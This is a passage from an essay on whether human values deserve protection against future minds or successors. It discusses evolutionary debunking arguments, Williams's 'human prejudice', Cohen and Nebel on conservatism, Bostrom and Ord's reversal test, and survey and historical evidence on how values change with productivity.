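Kahane considered several ways to defend the belief that pain is bad against the evolutionary argument, and found that each also supports partiality. If reason can confirm that pain is bad even though natural selection led us to think so, a mother can claim that reason also confirms her special duty to her child. If realists may assume that pain is bad when they explain why their moral beliefs are reliable, as Enoch assumed that survival is valuable, she may assume her duty. Kahane's reply assumes that these convictions are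 equally secure, which a utilitarian could deny. But the utilitarian would then need a separate argument that the mother's conviction fails on reflection, and that would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary.

If nobody can stop the argument from evolution, the contented worker's happiness would no longer count in its favour. A utilitarian might fall back on the theory that people do well when they get what they want, since the worker wants only work and gets plenty of it. But Kahane thought selection could explain our belief in the value of satisfied desires almost as easily as our belief about pain. The ideals he thought might survive included the ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God, neither of which would interest the worker. Few people would accept a theory based on such ideals, and Kahane did not recommend one. He advised utilitarians to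 stop using evolution to attack rival views.

Vavova reached a similar verdict on an earlier attempt. Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene had noted that many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person rather than five, but would not push one person in front of it to save five. They attributed the difference to our ancestors' long experience of close-range violence. Vavova replied that people who see no moral difference between pushing a person and pulling a lever already have a reason to distrust the intuition against pushing, without appealing to evolution. If an intuition's evolutionary history were enough to discredit it, the same argument would cast doubt on the sympathy that utilitarians extend to strangers.

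Roger Crisp (2025), who had introduced an online discussion of the original paper, returned to the debate after thirteen years in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He still thought the paper's argument uneven. He argued that evolution should produce creatures that care somewhat more about themselves and their relatives than about others, but not the belief that one's own good is all that matters, so complete egoism withstands the argument as well as complete impartiality does. He strongly suspected that most rational people would reject Sidgwick's claim that our greater duty to our own children is certainly not self-evident. He also noted that the religious traditions mostly base benevolence on roles and reciprocity, which differ greatly from an impersonal concern for all.

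Even so, Crisp has moved towards their conclusion about self-interest. He imagined visiting two planets, one whose inhabitants will sacrifice value for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. He found the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's. An egoist relies on the fact that a certain life is his own, which Crisp now thinks is a less secure basis for a judgement than the amount of value at stake. He also now takes more seriously the Buddhist view that there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self to favour.

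Crisp's planets make it harder to defend human values just on the grounds that they are ours. They do not show what is valuable, so someone who thinks a life without love is impoverished can say that the contented workers' world resembles the planet where people waste value. Crisp recommends suspending judgement when equally capable philosophers disagree, as they do on this question.

### If value depends on those who value

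Kahane mentioned giving up realism as another way to keep the conviction that suffering is bad. Singer had told him privately that he would be inclined to take this option if the argument against realism proved irresistible.

Street had wanted that outcome from the start. She used as an illustration an antirealist view on which a person's reasons depend on which of their value judgements would survive being tested against all the others. Selection made us averse to broken bones, and the aversion survives the test, so broken bones are bad. This removes the coincidence, because nobody had to perceive an independent truth. People can still make mistakes. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgement would not survive comparison with his others.

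As Vavova put it, antirealists think that our values determine what is valuable, so they need not worry about where those values came from. A contingent origin also doesn't make a value replaceable. Whether a mother would lose something by exchanging her child for another is a question about value, and on this view she has to answer it starting from the attitudes she has.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from antirealism, that if value depends on attitudes, nothing can go wrong as long as future minds like what they get. But something a mind enjoys can be bad for its other aims, as one of Street's examples shows. A patient with a broken leg takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation he used to hate. Street thought it implausible to insist that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. He should nonetheless let the leg heal, because he needs to walk to do most of the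 things he cares about.

The contented worker has no such aims, because its employer has removed them. If its few judgements agree with one another, we have no grounds, on a view like Street's, for calling it mistaken. A person alive today can be right by her standards to regard the worker's world as a terrible loss, even though the worker is right by its own to miss nothing, and no further standard exists to decide between them. The utilitarian who welcomes that world has a similar problem. Kahane observed that strict impartiality is very hard to defend if morality is built out of human sentiments, since those include the ones that make people resist utilitarianism.

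### Yudkowsky and the charge of circularity

In a series of 2008 essays on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he then shared with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, defended judging values by the values one already has. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he began with belief. Someone who asks why we should expect the future to resemble the past will eventually hear that this expectation has worked before, but that answer assumes that the future will resemble the past. Yudkowsky thought that she should keep asking, but that she has to examine her way of thinking with the mind she has, since she has no other, and should use all of it.

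Yudkowsky applied the same approach to morality in *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, using imaginary creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the right size, which turns out to be any prime number. He denied that these creatures disagree with us about what is right, because they are asking which heaps are prime, while people who argue about right and wrong are asking about things such as life, happiness and freedom. On his account, "right" refers to what human moral reasoning is about, so killing would not become right if a pill made everyone love it. People would then care about something other than what is right.

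Street had discussed this type of move two years earlier. A philosopher can fix the meaning of "good" by the attitudes people actually have, so that a later change of attitude would not change what is good. She objected that other creatures can do the same. When we say the contented worker's life is bad and the worker says it is good, each of us is correct in our own sense of "good", and we are talking past each other. No standard independent of both sides makes one sense better. She therefore classed such views as antirealist, even though they allow people to say that some things would be wrong whatever anyone came to think.

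Yudkowsky could accept most of this. He never claimed that an argument could persuade every possible mind, and Rorty had also given up that hope. What his account adds is a reply to people who say that a future must be good if its inhabitants approve of it, because their approval does not settle the question we are asking. (*Value is Fragile*, which he published the following January, makes the further claim that a future lacking even one part of human values could be almost worthless.)

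Critics may say that this is circular, because we use our own values to judge both the worker's values and ours, so ours are bound to come out ahead. Street's remark about correcting distorted judgements with other distorted judgements sounds like the same complaint, but she was addressing realists. "Distorted" implies that selection has led us away from an independent truth, and someone who doubts that such a truth exists does not have that worry.

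The comparison with belief doesn't completely answer the charge. A creature that refuses to learn from experience will keep being surprised, whatever it thinks of its own methods, but having bad values doesn't lead to similar surprises. The contented worker could go forever without an experience that showed it the worth of an idle afternoon.

Even so, judging values by other values is a real test, because people often fail it. A man who would ruin his suit to save a drowning child but ignores a starving child overseas may look for a difference that justifies this and find none. His concern for the first child then gives him a reason to change. The contented worker passes the test at once, because its employer has left it with only one desire and no others to conflict with it. A person whose values have survived many such conflicts has more reason to rely on them than she had before, but she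 still can't offer the worker anything it would count as a reason.

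## 2006 to 2015: whether a value deserves protection because it is ours or already exists

A person may have a reason to protect her own way of life even if she cannot give the contented worker any reason to want leisure. People seldom defend their families or home towns by proving them better than all others. Two philosophers developed defences that likewise do not require our values to be the best. Bernard Williams (2006) argued in *The Human Prejudice* that loyalty can give us reason to protect something because it is ours. G. A. Cohen (2011) argued in *Rescuing conservatism* that a valuable thing can deserve protection because it already exists, even if something better could replace it.

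### Williams on what matters to us

People have long believed that humanity has a definite importance in the universe, and Williams found this belief even in writers who thought little of humanity. Luther considered people wretched, but he also thought that God cared intensely about their wretchedness. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how small and brief human life is, which Williams suspected was the same belief with the importance set close to zero. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

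Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view, so human activities cannot be judged significant or insignificant from one. They are important from our point of view, and that is enough to explain how we treat one another. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. In his view, we do this because human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, and we need not believe that they matter more in any absolute sense.

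Peter Singer thought that properties such as self-awareness and rationality gave better reasons than species membership for taking the killing of a creature seriously. Williams asked why these properties should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, because we also value human beings. If they count because a world that contains them is simply better, the argument relies on the cosmic point of view again. The variety of insects is at least as amazing as human culture, and there is no standard outside us for ranking one above the other.

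Singer's side can reply that it doesn't need the cosmic point of view either. According to the course notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, people who judge that humans are not more important than animals also judge from a human point of view. A utilitarian who counts the happiness of a trillion contented workers therefore can't claim cosmic support for his view, but the lack of such support is no argument for preferring one's own species. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but more or less accepts this. He thinks Williams has no real argument against a person who values rationality and sentience but not humanity as such, except that her values have no firmer foundation than Williams's own.

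Williams also attacked a device that many utilitarians use to correct for bias, an imaginary observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thought that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu each replied in 2009 that the observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau answers that no sane person in such torment could weigh it calmly against pleasure. He may be right, but people can add up suffering without feeling it, as an accountant adds up other people's losses. Williams's argument is a good reason not to try to feel what the observer feels, but a much weaker reason to deny that everyone's suffering matters equally.

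### The comparison with racism

"He's white" is a bad reason for giving a man a job, and critics say that "she's human" is no better as a reason for special concern. Williams answered that few racists had treated race as a reason by itself. Some discriminated without justifying themselves. Others, once they had to answer their victims or their own doubts, claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims would have been relevant if true, but they were false and served to keep the system going. People who favour human beings say so openly, for instance when they speak of human rights, and don't usually justify it by claiming that humans are superior.

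Tatiana Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, called Savulescu's reply the most thorough attack on Williams. Savulescu objected that the difference between racism and favouring humans is an accident of history, since a racist could drop his theories about intelligence and say that he favours white people because they are white. Grau responds that Williams was describing how these prejudices have worked, not how they must work. This is correct as a reading of Williams, but Savulescu's imagined racist still shows that a lack of further reasons does not make a loyalty respectable. Williams had conceded that the difference does not rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice.

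His better answer was that women and black people can speak for themselves, so a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. Animals cannot argue or ask for a justification, so the only question there can be about them is how we should treat them.

This answer works for cows and chickens but not for most of the successors futurists discuss. A copied human mind, for example, could demand a justification. Williams wrote that if intelligent creatures arrived from space, anybody who thought it was just a question of how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. He compared loyalty to humanity in that situation to loyalty to a nation or an ethnic group. He knew that such loyalties often come with lies and violence, but he also thought they can give a life a rich and particular character.

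### Aliens who mean well

Hostile aliens are an easy case, because we would defend ourselves. Williams was more interested in aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. Experience has taught them that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already have. We seldom need to put it into words because no other creature on earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own.

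Williams then asked how far the collaborators would go. They rely on principles they share with the aliens, and those principles may not protect human peculiarities. Suppose the aliens conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us altogether. A collaborator who hesitates cannot be sure that her reluctance isn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

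Singer's reply, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct and accept removal. Savulescu suggested that people could resist out of self-interest, although he also wrote that we might have reason to create "such vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that this suggestion doesn't answer Williams, who had asked whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Self-interest would also give no reason to resist a slow replacement that began after everyone now alive had died.

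Singer's position is consistent, and Williams's story does not refute it. The story shows what strict concern for overall welfare might require, and readers have to decide whether they can accept that. Williams also underestimated the collaborators' options. A collaborator who believes in rights can refuse to let the aliens kill or alter people without their consent, and can say that humans would owe the aliens the same, without appealing to species loyalty. But a rule about consent does not help when nobody is killed or altered, as when an employer makes copies of the one worker who doesn't care about free evenings.

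It is also unclear whether the contented worker counts as one of us. Savulescu called species membership arbitrary because it depends only on being able to interbreed or having a certain chromosomal structure. He imagined that we discovered half the people around us were made of silicon rather than carbon, and thought we would hardly mind. Grau agrees that we would hardly mind, but he concludes that loyalty follows the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours.

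If Grau is right, that idea might also include copied minds. Emulations remember human childhoods and speak human languages, so a loyal human might think of them as her own people. Her loyalty would then be a reason to care about the contented workers, and no longer a simple reason to oppose their world. She could still object that editing had removed so much from them that they were no longer recognisably human, but her objection would then depend on what they had lost.

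### Cohen on keeping what is valuable

Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended a bias towards keeping what has value even if something more valuable could replace it. He based this on two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value it has. Particular valuing means valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, while personal valuing means valuing it because of its special relation to oneself.

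Particular valuing may lead someone to want a medieval bridge kept in a town she has never visited, even if engineers could replace it with a more beautiful one, because the old bridge is a fine thing and would be gone. She may also keep an ordinary kitchen table because her children did their homework at it, but this is personal valuing and gives a stranger no reason to keep the table. Cohen briefly considered another conservative idea, that people must accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything. But he concentrated on particular value, according to Ralf Bader's review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2013), the collection that includes Cohen's chapter.

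Personal valuing is close to the loyalty Williams described. Particular valuing is more useful in an argument with outsiders because it doesn't depend on who is speaking. If human friendship and idle conversation are valuable things, a visitor from another planet has a reason not to destroy them, even if he could replace them with something better and has no affection for human beings.

Cohen's bias covers only what is of value, so it does not protect injustice. Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, explains that preserving an unjust or harmful state of affairs preserves "bearers of disvalue". A slaveholder can't use Cohen's view to defend slavery, but he might try to use it to defend the poetry that his leisure makes possible. The limit is harder to apply in this case because a valuable practice and an unjust one may depend on each other. Cohen's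 conservatism gives a reason to keep the poetry but does not establish that this reason outweighs the slaves' claim to freedom.

Cohen also did not say how strong the reason is in general. In 2007 he circulated a draft titled *A Truth in Conservatism*. Harry (2007), in a post on the blog Crooked Timber titled *The Truth in Conservatism*, quoted the draft's warning not to expect an account of how far practice should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. If the contented workers' trillions of happy lives count for anything, we have to compare them with whatever their arrival would destroy, and Cohen's reason cannot settle that comparison unless we know how strong it is.

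### The reversal tests

Psychologists have found that people often prefer an option because it is the one they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service at the higher price.

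Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They are cautious about attributing this bias to students in an experiment where about 90 per cent kept the gift they had received, a mug or a chocolate bar, rather than exchange it. The students may have become fond of their gifts, and fondness need not be an error. Cohen could call this fondness personal valuing. But someone judging whether a change would be good for the world is supposed to do more than report what she is fond of.

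They proposed the reversal test to detect the bias:

1. Take a proposal to change some parameter, such as average intelligence, that a critic thinks would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the critic about a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks that this would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level cannot be improved on. If she cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

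The reasoning is that a parameter may have many possible values but few local optima, meaning values from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be surprising if the present value were one of them. Michael Sandel opposed genetic enhancement because he thought parents should be open to what they have not chosen, but he also seemed to think that parents already control their children too much. His view may therefore pass the test, because he would welcome a change in the opposite direction, toward less control.

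The reversal test also applies to how much leisure people want. Suppose that people want five hours a day on average, and that a treatment could reduce this to four. A critic says this would be bad because they would have less time for friends, music and doing nothing. If she thinks it would be good for them to want six hours, the test does not count against her, but she should favour a treatment that has that effect. If she does not, she has to explain why five is the right number.

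Bostrom and Ord discuss several explanations a critic might give. One is that natural selection may have set the parameter at its best value, as it probably did with the size of the human heart relative to the body. This would require the trait to do the same job now as it did in the Pleistocene, with the same trade-offs, and to affect well-being as it once affected reproduction. A taste for rest that helped foragers save energy hardly meets those conditions. The critic could also point to the burden of changing, which may make it sensible for the United States to keep its customary measurements even if metric ones are better, although a transition happens only once and its benefits can last.

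Risk is a more serious reason to favour the status quo, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and people tend to imagine losses more vividly. Bostrom and Ord describe a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, humour or science. The example is a good warning about the limits of imagination, though the people who now call the result a success are the ones it produced. Changing what people want carries the additional risk that, if the change turns out badly, those who have changed may not want to reverse it.

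The critic can also answer that the contented worker wants no leisure at all, not just slightly less than we do. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The critic can therefore believe that wanting no leisure would be terrible and wanting sixteen hours would be bad, without believing that five is exactly right. The test is a much weaker challenge to her objection to the worker than to the view that every small change is bad.

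To deal with costs and risks together, Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test. It starts with a poison that enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists can offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy, and surely they should. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than people were before it came. Hardly anyone would put poison in the water to prevent this. The general procedure is as follows:

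1. Imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the parameter, and ask whether an intervention to keep it at its present level would be good.
2. If so, imagine that the natural factor is about to vanish, and ask whether it would be good to undo the intervention.
3. If not, there is a strong case for making the intervention even if the natural factor had never existed.

People who decide not to restore the poison have already taken into account any drawbacks and risks of greater intelligence.

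Bostrom and Ord's tests don't favour change in every case. Suppose people want five hours of leisure, a chemical makes them want six, and a permanent drug brings the desire back to five. When the chemical disappears, they will want only four. Many would see nothing absurd in a second drug to restore the lost hour. Bostrom and Ord similarly thought people might reasonably prevent both a fall in height and a later rise.

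More importantly, a desire for leisure is one of the standards by which people judge consequences, while intelligence and height are not. Greater intelligence helps people pursue almost any aim, so supporters and opponents of enhancement can largely agree on which consequences would be better. But somebody who thinks five hours of leisure is about right will conclude that a population wanting four or six would live worse. Her preference comes out as optimal because she used it to judge what is optimal, so there is no coincidence to explain. On an antirealist view like Street's, she may need no further explanation. A realist will still want a reason to think that her standard is accurate, and she has given none.

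### Nebel's reply

Nebel questioned whether preferring the status quo has to be irrational. He defined status quo bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, which leaves open whether the preference is reasonable. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a new one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected because the company had withdrawn the old one, and they were not necessarily wrong about the taste.

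Nebel argued that economists cannot consistently call a preference for the status quo irrational, as they often do, while holding that our reasons depend on what we prefer. If people still prefer the status quo when they are well informed and thinking clearly, a theory that bases reasons on preferences gives no basis for criticising them. Calling the preference arbitrary does not provide one. If a genie offered to switch British traffic to the right without accidents or expense, Parliament would seem to have no reason to refuse. In Nebel's view, this is because Parliament has no reason today to prefer the left for its own sake, whatever reasons legislators once had for choosing it.

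Cohen's conservatism gives such a reason in other cases. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job should not think that the new children make up for the ones he lost. Nebel thought that something similar applies to works of art, cultures and institutions, including practices and traditions. Losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain another of equal value, so the aversion to loss that psychologists treat as an error is sometimes correct.

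A critic of the reversal test can oppose changes in both directions on the grounds that either would destroy existing things of value. If people wanted an hour less leisure, long family dinners and amateur choirs might die out. If they wanted an hour more, some crafts that demand years of practice might die out. She does not have to claim that the current five hours of leisure is the best amount, only that people have built good things around it. Nebel called this a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss.

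Cohen had denied that the reversal test applied to his view, because Bostrom and Ord were discussing the value of consequences and he was not a consequentialist. Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Savulescu still suspected that his conservatism was status quo bias. Nebel agreed that it was status quo bias but denied that this made it irrational.

Nebel also thought Cohen's view affects how good outcomes are. Suppose I can save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from my mother, who would then drown. Judged by deaths alone, the outcome seems better if I take it. But acting rightly may itself improve an outcome, and Nebel thought this could be enough to make the outcome better if I leave her the lifebuoy. If so, preserving valuable things because we have reason to preserve them can also improve the outcome. Consequentialists would reject this, since they think an act is right only because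 its outcome is good. Nebel did not claim to have proved Cohen's principle. He showed that anyone who accepts it can answer a charge of bias, but not that the contented workers' world would be worse than ours.

### Values and the things that bear them

Cohen's conservatism protects particular things that have value, such as a friendship, a choir or the custom of keeping Sunday free. It gives us no direct reason to want the love of leisure to exist in new places or to return after it has died out. A custom can outlive everyone who practises it today, so conservatism can protect a value for as long as the custom continues. But if people gave up the custom and later forgot it, the principle would provide no reason to invent it again. Nebel developed Cohen's view further in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), where he compared three explanations of why existing things should be preserved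 and preferred the "object-affecting" one.

Because the principle concerns whatever exists, its implications change when the world does. Nebel discusses a person who prefers x to y when x is the status quo and y to x when y is. Following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, he writes this as *x* ≻<sub>*x*</sub> *y* and *y* ≻<sub>*y*</sub> *x*, where the subscript marks the starting point. The two preferences don't contradict each other because they are never held from the same starting point. Let x be a society that values leisure and y the society of contented workers. If both contain valuable things, a conservative today has a reason to prevent y, and a conservative among the workers will have a reason to prevent a return to x.

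The worker's own preference is a separate question. Amartya Sen described oppressed people, such as a dominated housewife, who come to want no more than they have. Nebel did not think conservatism had to endorse such preferences. He held that the housewife has reasons not to want domination, whatever she has come to prefer, and that an irrational preference does not determine what is good for her. The same applies to the contented worker only if a life of nothing but work is bad in the way that domination is. A conservative who thinks it is bad in that way is making a claim about what is good for the worker, which goes beyond Cohen's principle.

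Loyalty can protect a value itself. Williams's resisters were defending a way of life they wanted to continue among people not yet born, and the aliens would have threatened it without hurting anybody. But people can also be loyal to one another, and the two loyalties sometimes conflict. The grandmother whose grandchildren are leaving her religion is loyal to both the religion and them. If human beings gradually and willingly came to want nothing but work, someone loyal to human beings might feel bound to support them, while someone loyal to the human way of life would feel bound to object.

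The employer who copies one indifferent worker until her copies outnumber the other ninety-nine does not destroy any of them. A conservative can object if the copies crowd out the others' evening classes and shared meals, but not if the employer leaves these alone and houses the copies elsewhere. The ninety-nine could still object, out of loyalty to their way of life, that it now belongs to a small minority. Once they have died and nobody wants free evenings, no one will be loyal to that way of life, and there will be nothing of it left to preserve under Cohen's principle. Anyone who thinks such a world would lack something has to argue that free evenings are good in themselves.

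## 2005 to 2015: the evidence that values follow productivity

People who worry about post-human futures often assume that societies' values change as they become richer and more productive. Researchers have tested this assumption. The largest body of evidence comes from the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of national populations have answered many of the same questions since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey's first four waves in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). Those waves ended in 2001 and covered 81 societies with 85 per cent of the world's people.

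### Two scales of values

Inglehart and Welzel averaged each country's answers and applied factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that vary together. Ten questions formed two groups of five. Where many people called God very important in their lives, many also took strong pride in their nation, wanted more respect for authority, thought abortion was never justifiable and preferred children to learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence. Inglehart and Welzel called these values traditional and their opposites secular-rational. The other five questions formed a scale from survival values to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security above self-expression, thought homosexuality was never justifiable, would not sign a petition, were wary of trusting others and described themselves as not very happy. Together the two scales accounted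 for 71 per cent of the variation between countries in the ten answers.

Some of these answers hardly express values. Unhappiness is not a conviction, and a person may refuse to sign a petition because she is afraid of the police. But the scales almost perfectly matched longer versions built from 22 questions.

Of the eighty societies on the map, all the high-income ones scored fairly high on both scales and all the low-income ones scored fairly low. Secular-rational values were also more common where more people worked in industry (a correlation of 0.61). Self-expression values were not, but they were more common where the service sector was large (0.73), and the balance between service and industrial jobs accounted for 67 per cent of the differences between countries in self-expression.

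Inglehart and Welzel explained this by what people experience. A farmer who depends on rain may pray for it. A factory worker depends less on nature and has less need to pray, but still spends the day obeying orders. They argued that people start to question authority in general when they can take survival for granted and their jobs require them to use their own judgement. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates seem to support this. Oil made their populations rich and secure without creating an economy of varied, skilled jobs, and self-expression values there remained weaker than in other rich countries. The process can also reverse, as it did in most of the former Soviet Union when economies collapsed in the 1990s.

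Inglehart and Welzel also compared generations, because a comparison between countries cannot show that any of them changed. In rich countries, younger people leaned much further towards secular-rational and self-expression values than their elders did. In poor countries that had seen no substantial growth for five decades, young and old gave much the same answers. If people became more traditional with age, the gap would appear in poor countries too. When they followed a generation from one survey wave to the next, it did not become more traditional as it grew older.

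Growth therefore seems to change a country's values mainly by changing the conditions in which children grow up. As younger generations replace older ones, the country's values shift, though few individuals need to change their minds. This is a little like copying the indifferent worker, except that the children form their values in response to the lives they have led.

Inglehart and Welzel then used the first three waves to estimate the answers in the fourth. Most of the estimates were roughly right, even for societies that had not taken part before. But their formula included each society's cultural history as well as its economy, so its success doesn't show that the economy is the main influence on values.

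So far, growth has tended to produce people who want their evenings free, and this evidence doesn't suggest that it turns them into contented workers. In countries that leaned towards survival values, more people said that leisure and friends were not very important in life, and more thought hard work was one of the most important things to teach a child. Rich countries leaned the other way.

### What later surveys added

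Later waves of the survey make the pattern look less universal. Between 1981 and 2022, the average answers of 76 countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 value questions asked in every wave. The spread of national opinion on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

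Wealth alone cannot explain the differences in values between places. Income per head doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places moved in the direction Inglehart and Welzel's theory predicts, but the gap in acceptance between them grew by half.

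Inglehart and Welzel had always expected values to differ between countries. They found that Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries formed separate clusters even after decades of economic change, and that the United States was far more traditional than other rich countries. The newer figures suggest that the same growth also changes values much more in some regions than in others. Countries with similar incomes still held similar values throughout the forty years, and income remained the best single predictor of which countries resembled each other.

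The evidence also covers smaller matters than religion or sex. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules for ordinary situations. These norms have generally become more permissive. So it is broadly true that values have changed as societies became more productive over the past half-century, but productivity leaves a great deal unexplained, and half a century is a short time.

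### Morris on energy

The historian Ian Morris (2015) argued in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that, over many thousands of years, the way a society gets its energy has limited how it can organise itself, and that each kind of organisation rewards particular values. Morris noted in *Prosperity in the very long run* that a person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay alive and can use any extra for other purposes. A Goodreads review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* gives his daily figures per person as no more than 10,000 kilocalories for foragers, 38,000 for people in Western economies in 1800 and 230,000 in the 1970s.

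According to Brent Ranalli's review *Fueling Value Change* (2016), Morris thinks people have become less tolerant of violence as they have captured more energy. He thinks tolerance of inequality, however, rose when farming replaced foraging and fell again with the use of fossil fuels. This pattern applies to varying degrees to inequality between rulers and subjects, rich and poor, and men and women.

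*Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, from the website 80,000 Hours, gives examples of how values differed between hunter-gatherer and farming societies. Most hunter-gatherers thought that a man who became too self-important should be put in his place, and they did not expect lifelong monogamy. Most farming societies considered slavery natural and sex before marriage an abomination, and they expected wives to obey husbands and commoners to obey kings. As 80,000 Hours summarises his explanation, Morris thinks that sharing power helped bands to hunt and gather, hierarchy produced the most grain and kept off raiders, and democracy and individuality have proved more productive in the modern economy. In his view, people then conclude that whichever system works best is also the most virtuous.

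The evidence for this is thinner than survey evidence, because no surveys exist from the Bronze Age. Danaher, writing for the think tank IEET, called the book probably his favourite of Morris's popular works but possibly the "flakiest" in its data. In a reply published in the volume, the classicist Richard Seaford questioned its main assumption, that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. According to Connor Pitetti's (2017) review, Seaford thought Morris had mistaken the ideology of late capitalism for a law of nature. Morris dismissed the charge.

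Morris's account of the modern period also fits awkwardly with the history of industrialization. Inglehart and Welzel point out that early industrial societies were almost as likely to become fascist or communist as democratic. Morris could reply that the dictatorships eventually lost. But the claim that the most productive values win in the long run is hard to test unless he specifies how long that is, and people may live under the losing system for generations before it falls.

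If Morris is right, we shouldn't expect today's values to be permanent. According to his publisher's description of the book, the current revolution in energy capture will very likely make our most cherished values useless. That prediction doesn't imply that the values that survive will be better.

### Korsgaard's reply

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made this objection in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), her chapter in Morris's book. She argued that explaining why people hold a value does not show that it is valid, and that people who accepted the explanation might stop holding the value.

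A theory like Morris's could weaken the values it explains if enough people came to believe it. Suppose a medieval peasant obeys his lord because he thinks obedience is right, and somebody persuades him that he thinks so only because obedient societies grow more grain. He may still want the grain, but one disobedient peasant will hardly affect the harvest, so wanting it gives him little reason to obey when nobody is watching. The belief had kept the harvest up because peasants saw obedience as more than a way to grow grain.

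This would not happen to every value. A mother's love for her child, for example, would survive the explanation. Beliefs that mainly serve someone else's interests are probably more vulnerable, since those who hold them have a motive to drop them once they realize this. The contented worker could be an exception, because it has no other desire that would make the truth about its love of work unwelcome.

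Korsgaard's distinction also applies to people who treat the spread of their values as evidence that those values are right. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on Slate Star Codex, one speaker is impressed that Western countries have converged on emancipation, free speech and decolonisation. The other replies that the West had spent the previous five hundred years acquiring colonies. An observer in 1750 could have used the same argument to conclude that colonialism was an objective moral truth. If Morris is right about farming, a philosopher who lived through its spread could have seen the growing acceptance of hierarchy as moral progress.

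### Hanson's scoring test

Hanson also divides values into those of foragers and those of farmers. In his view, farming forced people to act against inclinations they had inherited from foragers, and wealth has recently allowed them to follow those inclinations again. Hanson (2026) argues in *Staying Like Foragers* that modern people favour equality because they are rich enough to do so, whereas Morris thinks they favour it because it is productive. If Hanson is right, forager values might not survive in a society that was highly productive as a whole but whose members had to compete hard to stay alive.

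To test whether the West has been returning to forager ways, Hanson asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in each of four periods. The models then classified each change as a move towards a forager style, towards a farmer style, or neither. Averaged over the three models, 37 per cent of the changes they could classify from 1400 to 1726 were towards the forager style. That share rose to 59 per cent from 1726 to 1826, 65 per cent from 1826 to 1926, and 89 per cent from 1926 to 2026.

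Hanson's theory predicts the large contrast between the earliest and latest periods, because the West became rich in between. The middle figures are weak evidence, because a hundred coin tosses will produce 59 or more heads about 4 per cent of the time, and because these percentages leave out the changes that the models could not classify.

A deeper problem with the method is that the same models chose the changes and scored them. Their lists depend on what people have written about, and modern authors may write more about the end of a hierarchy than about the slow growth of a new one. A large corporation or a school timetable imposes discipline that a forager would hate, but the models may not list such things as "cultural changes". They may also have learned Hanson's theory from his posts on the subject, which began in 2010. The three models were trained on much the same text, so their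 answers are not independent. A stronger test would have historians who don't know the theory list the changes and other people score them.

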